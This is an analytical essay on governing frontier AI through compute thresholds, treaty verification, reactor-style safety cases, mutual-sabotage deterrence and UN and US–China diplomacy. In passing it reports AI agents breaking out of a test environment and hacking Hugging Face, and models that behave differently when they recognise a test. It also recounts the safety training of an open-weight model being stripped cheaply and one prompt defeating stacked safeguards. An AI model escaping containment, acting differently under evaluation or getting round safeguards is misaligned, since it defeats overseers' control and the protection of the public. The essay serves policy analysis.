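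Sastry and colleagues concede several other limits. Buyers get around export controls by smuggling chips, renting them through foreign cloud services or using larger numbers of weaker ones. Over time, the controls also encourage the excluded country to build its own supply chain, much as the Anglo-American hold on uranium ore ended when others found new sources. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind general models such as GPT-4. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can skip the expensive training. Researchers removed the safety training from one such model, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with a single chip and $200.

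The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Klyman and Piliero also think governments can control compute and so influence who builds the most advanced models. The two sides still disagree about how long such control would last and whether it would cover the models that matter.

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

An illustrative calculation shows the problem. Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations to train a model and wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. The developer then needs:

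10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. Over those two years, the chips' power demand would fall from about 41 megawatts to just over one, which is much easier to hide.

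The result depends heavily on the rate. The estimates that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues cited in 2023 imply a tenfold gain every two years. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests a sixtyfold annual gain for developers catching up with an existing capability. A critic replied that this figure came mainly from including models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

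| Assumed efficiency gain | Chips needed at first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 32,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Sixfold a year | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 32,000 | 540 | 9 |

All three rows assume that chips stay the same and that the second developer knows the better methods. Faster chips would lower the numbers further, and secrecy about algorithms would raise them. Even the slowest rate would be a serious problem for an inspectorate that relies on a fixed threshold.

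Sastry and colleagues reply that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time, while the compute needed to train frontier models rises. If the newest and strongest models are always the most dangerous, a regulator can keep watching the few companies able to train them. But a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone design a pathogen, stays dangerous when a much smaller developer can afford to train a model that has it. They suggest using the time before that happens to build defences, which treats compute control as a way to delay the danger.

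Recent disclosures suggest that the interval may be short. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would have fallen below the general reporting threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have needed more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

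Another reason for caution is that the figure covers only the training of released models, while developers also use compute for the experiments that make training efficient. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival could train a similar model cheaply by copying Anthropic's methods, but would need many more chips if it had to discover them itself.

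Deciding what to count is also becoming harder. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get large gains from later stages, and from training on the output of other models, which current rules often leave out. Progress in the first stage has accelerated too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's prediction errors on a fixed set of its own code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute may explain part of this acceleration, so it doesn't directly measure efficiency, but it makes older estimates a doubtful basis for a treaty.

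Evidence from chip controls gives more support to the idea that compute is a chokepoint. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. The sources' interests are unknown, and the rule is too new to have tested the forecast. If the forecast is right, even a capable company with good algorithms can't easily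 do without the chips.

A delay of that kind matters in a race between companies. It does less to stop a capability from spreading, because the best models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the leading closed ones. Chip controls would have to be combined with limits on releasing weights and protection against their theft, and nuclear supplier groups offer no precedent for either.

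### What inspectors could verify

The record of nuclear inspections is encouraging but thin. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying agreements on nonproliferation, American and Russian weapons limits, and nuclear tests. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq. However, Baker found only a few known attempts at serious violations, and the record would not include any that went undetected.

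Baker draws three lessons for rules on AI training that uses large numbers of specialised chips. Secrecy need not prevent inspection, because the superpowers told each other even where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspecting data centres would probably cost no more than the nuclear safeguards states already accept. And governments can start with a limited system, because each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. His optimism depends on preparation, above all on developing ways to check what chips have done without exposing their owner's data and software.

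*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-layer plan for verifying computing work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would check that declared work matched the developer's description, and look for undeclared work and hidden data centres.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the chip's supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably get round them |
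| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | A cheat might design code or data to fool the check | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Few people may know, and those few may be loyal | Could start soon |
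| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use for other treaties |

The sensor layer most closely resembles nuclear material accounting. Inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with the total the chips could have done, given their power use. An unexplained gap would be the equivalent of missing plutonium.

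Such a gap could be large. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips, publish how much goes to improving capabilities, and let an outside auditor check the figures. They say their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they say, the error could be limited to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, a 6 per cent error in the total would leave 60,000 unaccounted for, nearly twice the 32,000 in the example above.

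A determined government could also train AI models outside the companies under inspection. The leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. With somewhat more work, inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that a data centre could answer users'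 questions but not join a large training run.

The substitution creates a political problem. The less inspectors can learn from sealed devices, the more they have to see for themselves. Companies fear losing secrets even to friendly outsiders, and would be much less willing to admit inspectors from a rival government. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company invited the assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

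Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, raise a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors could use neutron emissions to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Despite research on the inner workings of neural networks, no test can yet show in advance, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, that an AI model won't cause harm.

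This objection is strong against a treaty that limits what models can do, but much weaker against one that limits chips, since a chip count is also a physical measurement. But Baker and colleagues admit that verifying a technical rule, such as a cap on operations, doesn't establish that the rule prevents the danger. Pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra and Denain analysed, may be a better measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on it, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

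### Safety rules borrowed from reactors

Domestic regulators can use nuclear safety methods without a treaty. Reactor engineers practise defence in depth, placing several barriers between a fault and a disaster. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core, a containment building encloses the vessel, and backup pumps and generators keep the core cool. Each barrier should still work if another fails.

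Engineers then use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate whether the barriers are good enough. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and how likely each safeguard is to fail, and multiply these numbers to estimate how often each sequence of failures would lead to disaster. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

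The developer has to make this case. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) would apply the same burden of proof to high-risk AI by requiring companies to present evidence that their work keeps risks below a regulator's limits, including evidence about security, safety culture and emergency plans. *Taking control* (2023) contrasts this with company policies that let development continue until tests find a dangerous capability. Hatz reports that Judge and colleagues (2025) also want regulators to act before harm occurs and to use their own technical expertise to follow systems through development, testing and deployment.

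Multiplying failure rates is only valid if safeguards fail independently. Suppose a dangerous event occurs once every ten years, and each of two safeguards fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail one time in 10,000, and disaster occurs once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Each safeguard still fails one time in a hundred, but both fail together about one time in 200. Disaster then occurs about once in 2,000 years, which is more often than the limit for reactors allows. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so having several of them helped little.

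AI safeguards are likely to share causes of failure. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to block dangerous answers. If it builds both models from the same base model, one cleverly worded prompt may defeat both. The six verification layers have a similar weakness, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence undermines both whistleblowing and interviews.

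AI developers also lack reliable failure rates to multiply. Reactor operators have decades of records on pumps and valves, which wear out in fairly regular ways. A successor may replace an AI model within months, and the model's failures aren't random, because attackers look for inputs that cause them. A developer that runs a million representative tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate on such inputs is below about three in a million. That limit doesn't apply to inputs chosen by attackers. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

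*Taking control* acknowledges that experts don't yet know how to demonstrate affirmative safety, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that full safety cases for much more advanced models aren't yet possible. A strict burden of proof would therefore work as a ban on such models until the science improves. Supporters may accept that result, but they should defend it as a ban. To avoid a ban, an AI regulator would have to accept weaker evidence than nuclear regulators accept for a reactor.

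### When verification works and agreement fails

Even excellent inspection can't guarantee that a treaty will last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although Baker found no known major failure in its verification system. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and Russia denied it. Better chips, sensors and audits can make an AI agreement possible to check, but governments must first value the limit more than the advantage of exceeding it.

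## Deterrence, crash programmes and diplomacy since 2023

American strategists who expect superintelligence to give whoever has it first a decisive advantage have proposed two opposing plans based on nuclear history. Some want the government to race for it, as the United States raced for the bomb. Others want the great powers to deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Diplomats have meanwhile pursued something closer to arms control, with modest results.

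### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) places the recommendation among growing calls for government involvement, and warns that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a crash programme would have to stop espionage, which Los Alamos failed to do, or American spending would also fund some of China's progress.

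Private companies, not the government, still build the leading American AI models. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, using the Department of Energy's data and supercomputers.

The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of racing an opponent whose progress is hidden. Allied scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By 1942, however, the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the remaining researchers never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers showing how far behind the Germans were. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, who later helped found the Pugwash conferences, was one of very few scientists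 who left because the fear of a German bomb no longer justified the work.

The parallel with China is loose. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so nobody has to guess whether they are competing. It is less clear that China's leaders are racing for superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. A crash programme could persuade China's leaders to race for superintelligence.

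### How mutual sabotage would work

The best-known case against a crash programme is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would work only if China accepted permanent inferiority or the risk of the United States losing control of its AI. They expect China to attack the project instead, and a huge computing complex would be easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead.

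Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It starts with each government spying on the other's laboratories and data centres for signs of an attempt to build superintelligence. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors, perhaps fast enough to leave every competitor behind. A government that sees this coming has reason to fear that its rival may keep control of the AI and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

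The threatened government therefore acts before the project succeeds. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at any stage. If both governments expect this response, neither has much reason to start such a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will behave roughly like this whether or not anyone recommends it, and they want to make the standoff safer. They propose that governments explain the stages of escalation to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Any agreement under MAIM would therefore result from a threat, whereas in the nuclear system states first agreed to inspection and then faced punishment if they broke the agreement.

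The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic of MAD into an equation. Suppose a first strike has probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons. Success is worth V, failure brings destruction that costs D, and the attack has an upfront cost of I. An attacker breaks even when:

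πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike that is 90 per cent likely to succeed is worthwhile once the prize exceeds about 12. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 910, so both sides can safely wait. Under the same paper's assumptions, the two sides in a race for AGI can't safely wait, because the loser cannot retaliate and also suffers if the winner's AI escapes control.

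MAIM would fill that gap by having states attack earlier, while the rival is still vulnerable. Mazarr objects that this inverts MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can adopt something easier to verify.

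The comparison with Iran points to a problem for MAIM, which depends on monitoring. The 2025 attacks disrupted IAEA inspections, so an attack that delays a programme can also make it harder to monitor.

### Whether the threat would deter

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could watch each other's AI projects closely enough for deterrence to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had built relatively cheaply. A government might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or overlook a real bid until it is too late. Progress may also come in bursts and across many sites, and spying to monitor a rival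 looks much like spying to steal from it.

Anthropic's success with relatively little training compute strengthens Arnold's point about algorithms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because governments would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

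Critics also question how much damage sabotage would do. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if someone corrupts the model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped either. A commenter on Hendrycks's post introducing the strategy, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, thought cyberattacks could disable data centres for days or weeks at most. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could bomb hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

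Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the best data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a fair description of AI development today, but their argument depends on these weaknesses lasting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists, so companies would need security that stops criminals but still lets a foreign intelligence service disrupt their projects. It is hard to see how anyone could hold security at that level.

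Deciding where to draw the line is harder still. Companies automate research gradually, so a government can approach a recursion without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone can see when a power grid fails, whereas METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement without that cooperation.

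Abecassis proposes drawing the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which spies and satellites can observe more easily. That would make MAIM much more like nuclear nonproliferation, but governments would have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind.

A limited attack could still become a war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches for signs of a breakthrough and is prone to misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the gradual steps of their ladder would give both sides time to negotiate. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. A government that had just lost a data centre might disagree, especially if it thought its project was harmless.

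Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough numbers on the argument for a case in which the United States leads. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down:

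0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These probabilities are one researcher's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points would give an overall estimate of 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15. Even so, his estimate shows how a strategy that needs several fairly likely things to go right in succession can fail, and here failure could mean war between nuclear powers.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep watching them, stay roughly level in AI, and above all make their societies better able to withstand accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want a more resilient AI industry, and draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. This approach is closer to MAD, since neither side could expect to win with a single strike.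 Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If a recursion produced a sudden leap, a promise not to interfere would favour whoever was ahead. Hiding and dispersing data centres, one of the protective steps he suggests, would also make treaty inspections harder.

### The UN debate on an AI agency

In June 2023, shortly after OpenAI's proposal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the advisory body he appointed, called for a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards and help for poorer countries, but did not recommend such an agency. It left open the possibility that states would need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and verify, if the risks became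 more serious.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel is much more like the IPCC-style commission that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 than like the IAEA.

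No international body can inspect an AI developer or data centre against the owner's wishes. The panel can't demand a company's records, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the IAEA's authority covers nuclear material, not AI. The nearest thing to compulsory inspection is the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can require documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine companies that refuse. The Commission has this leverage because companies want to sell in Europe. The act doesn't cover military systems.

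Incidents in 2026 nevertheless brought frontier AI to the Security Council. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Scientific Panel described the episode in September, as the General Assembly opened. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in that session's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

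The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, has long wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI, and in July 2025 it also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. But China has not had to show whether it would admit an institution's inspectors, which is harder than supporting the institution. Both countries can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce a limit.

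Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is doubtful about copying his agency's role for AI. Argentina nominated him in 2025 to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general. In a July 2026 interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said he was no great supporter of "AI governance" because algorithms are so complex that nobody could understand what was happening in Russia, China and the United States and claim to govern it all. He preferred some common criteria and direct work with leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom.

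Another candidate for Guterres's job, Ivonne A-Baki, took nearly the opposite view in September, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026), said that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China had to cooperate. She was explaining why the world needs such control, while Grossi questioned whether anyone could carry it out. His experience gives weight to his doubts, but he was speaking about AI as a whole, and inspectors who only had to count chips would have a much simpler task.

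On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic rules for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Regulating AI as an industry would demand less of states than the IAEA model he cited in 2023. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

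### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries have made more progress on narrow questions. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and a year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents after a summit in September 2026. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

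The incident channel has a nuclear precedent outside the IAEA. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapon accident that could risk war. The AI channel helps a government explain that an AI agent attacking foreign computers is out of control rather than following orders. Neither side has to limit its AI or let anyone check what it is building, which is probably why the two could agree on the channel quickly.

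Three years of diplomacy show that present governments accept talks, scientific advice and warnings about accidents, and that the United States openly rejects global governance. This record is too short to show that stronger control is impossible. The Baruch Plan had failed by 1948, but states signed the NPT twenty years later. The record also can't show how leaders would react to an AI disaster much worse than the incidents of 2026, or whether China would accept in practice what it supports in speeches.

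### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have run for longer. They began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told a Vienna conference attended by more than 140 countries that this was his generation's "Oppenheimer moment". He wanted governments to act before such weapons filled the battlefield, and to ensure that humans still decided who lives and dies. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had already asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

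The phrase conveys urgency but fits the history poorly. Robert Oppenheimer helped build the bomb before he argued for international control, and the plan he worked on failed. Autonomous weapons also have no equivalent of the first nuclear test, so governments can disagree about whether the moment has arrived or already passed. The United States and Russia have long resisted a new treaty, and the United States has argued that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Comparing them to the bomb presupposes that they are unusually dangerous, which a government that expects autonomy to make its weapons more accurate would dispute.

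Schallenberg's appeal helped to build support. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But on 24 November 2026, five weeks before the end of the target year for a treaty, Guterres was still urging states to begin negotiating one. Twelve years of talks, which are better evidence than three, suggest that a large majority can't produce a binding limit in a forum where any military power can block it. The supporters could negotiate without the objectors, as the opponents of cluster munitions did, but the first treaty would then probably leave out some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.
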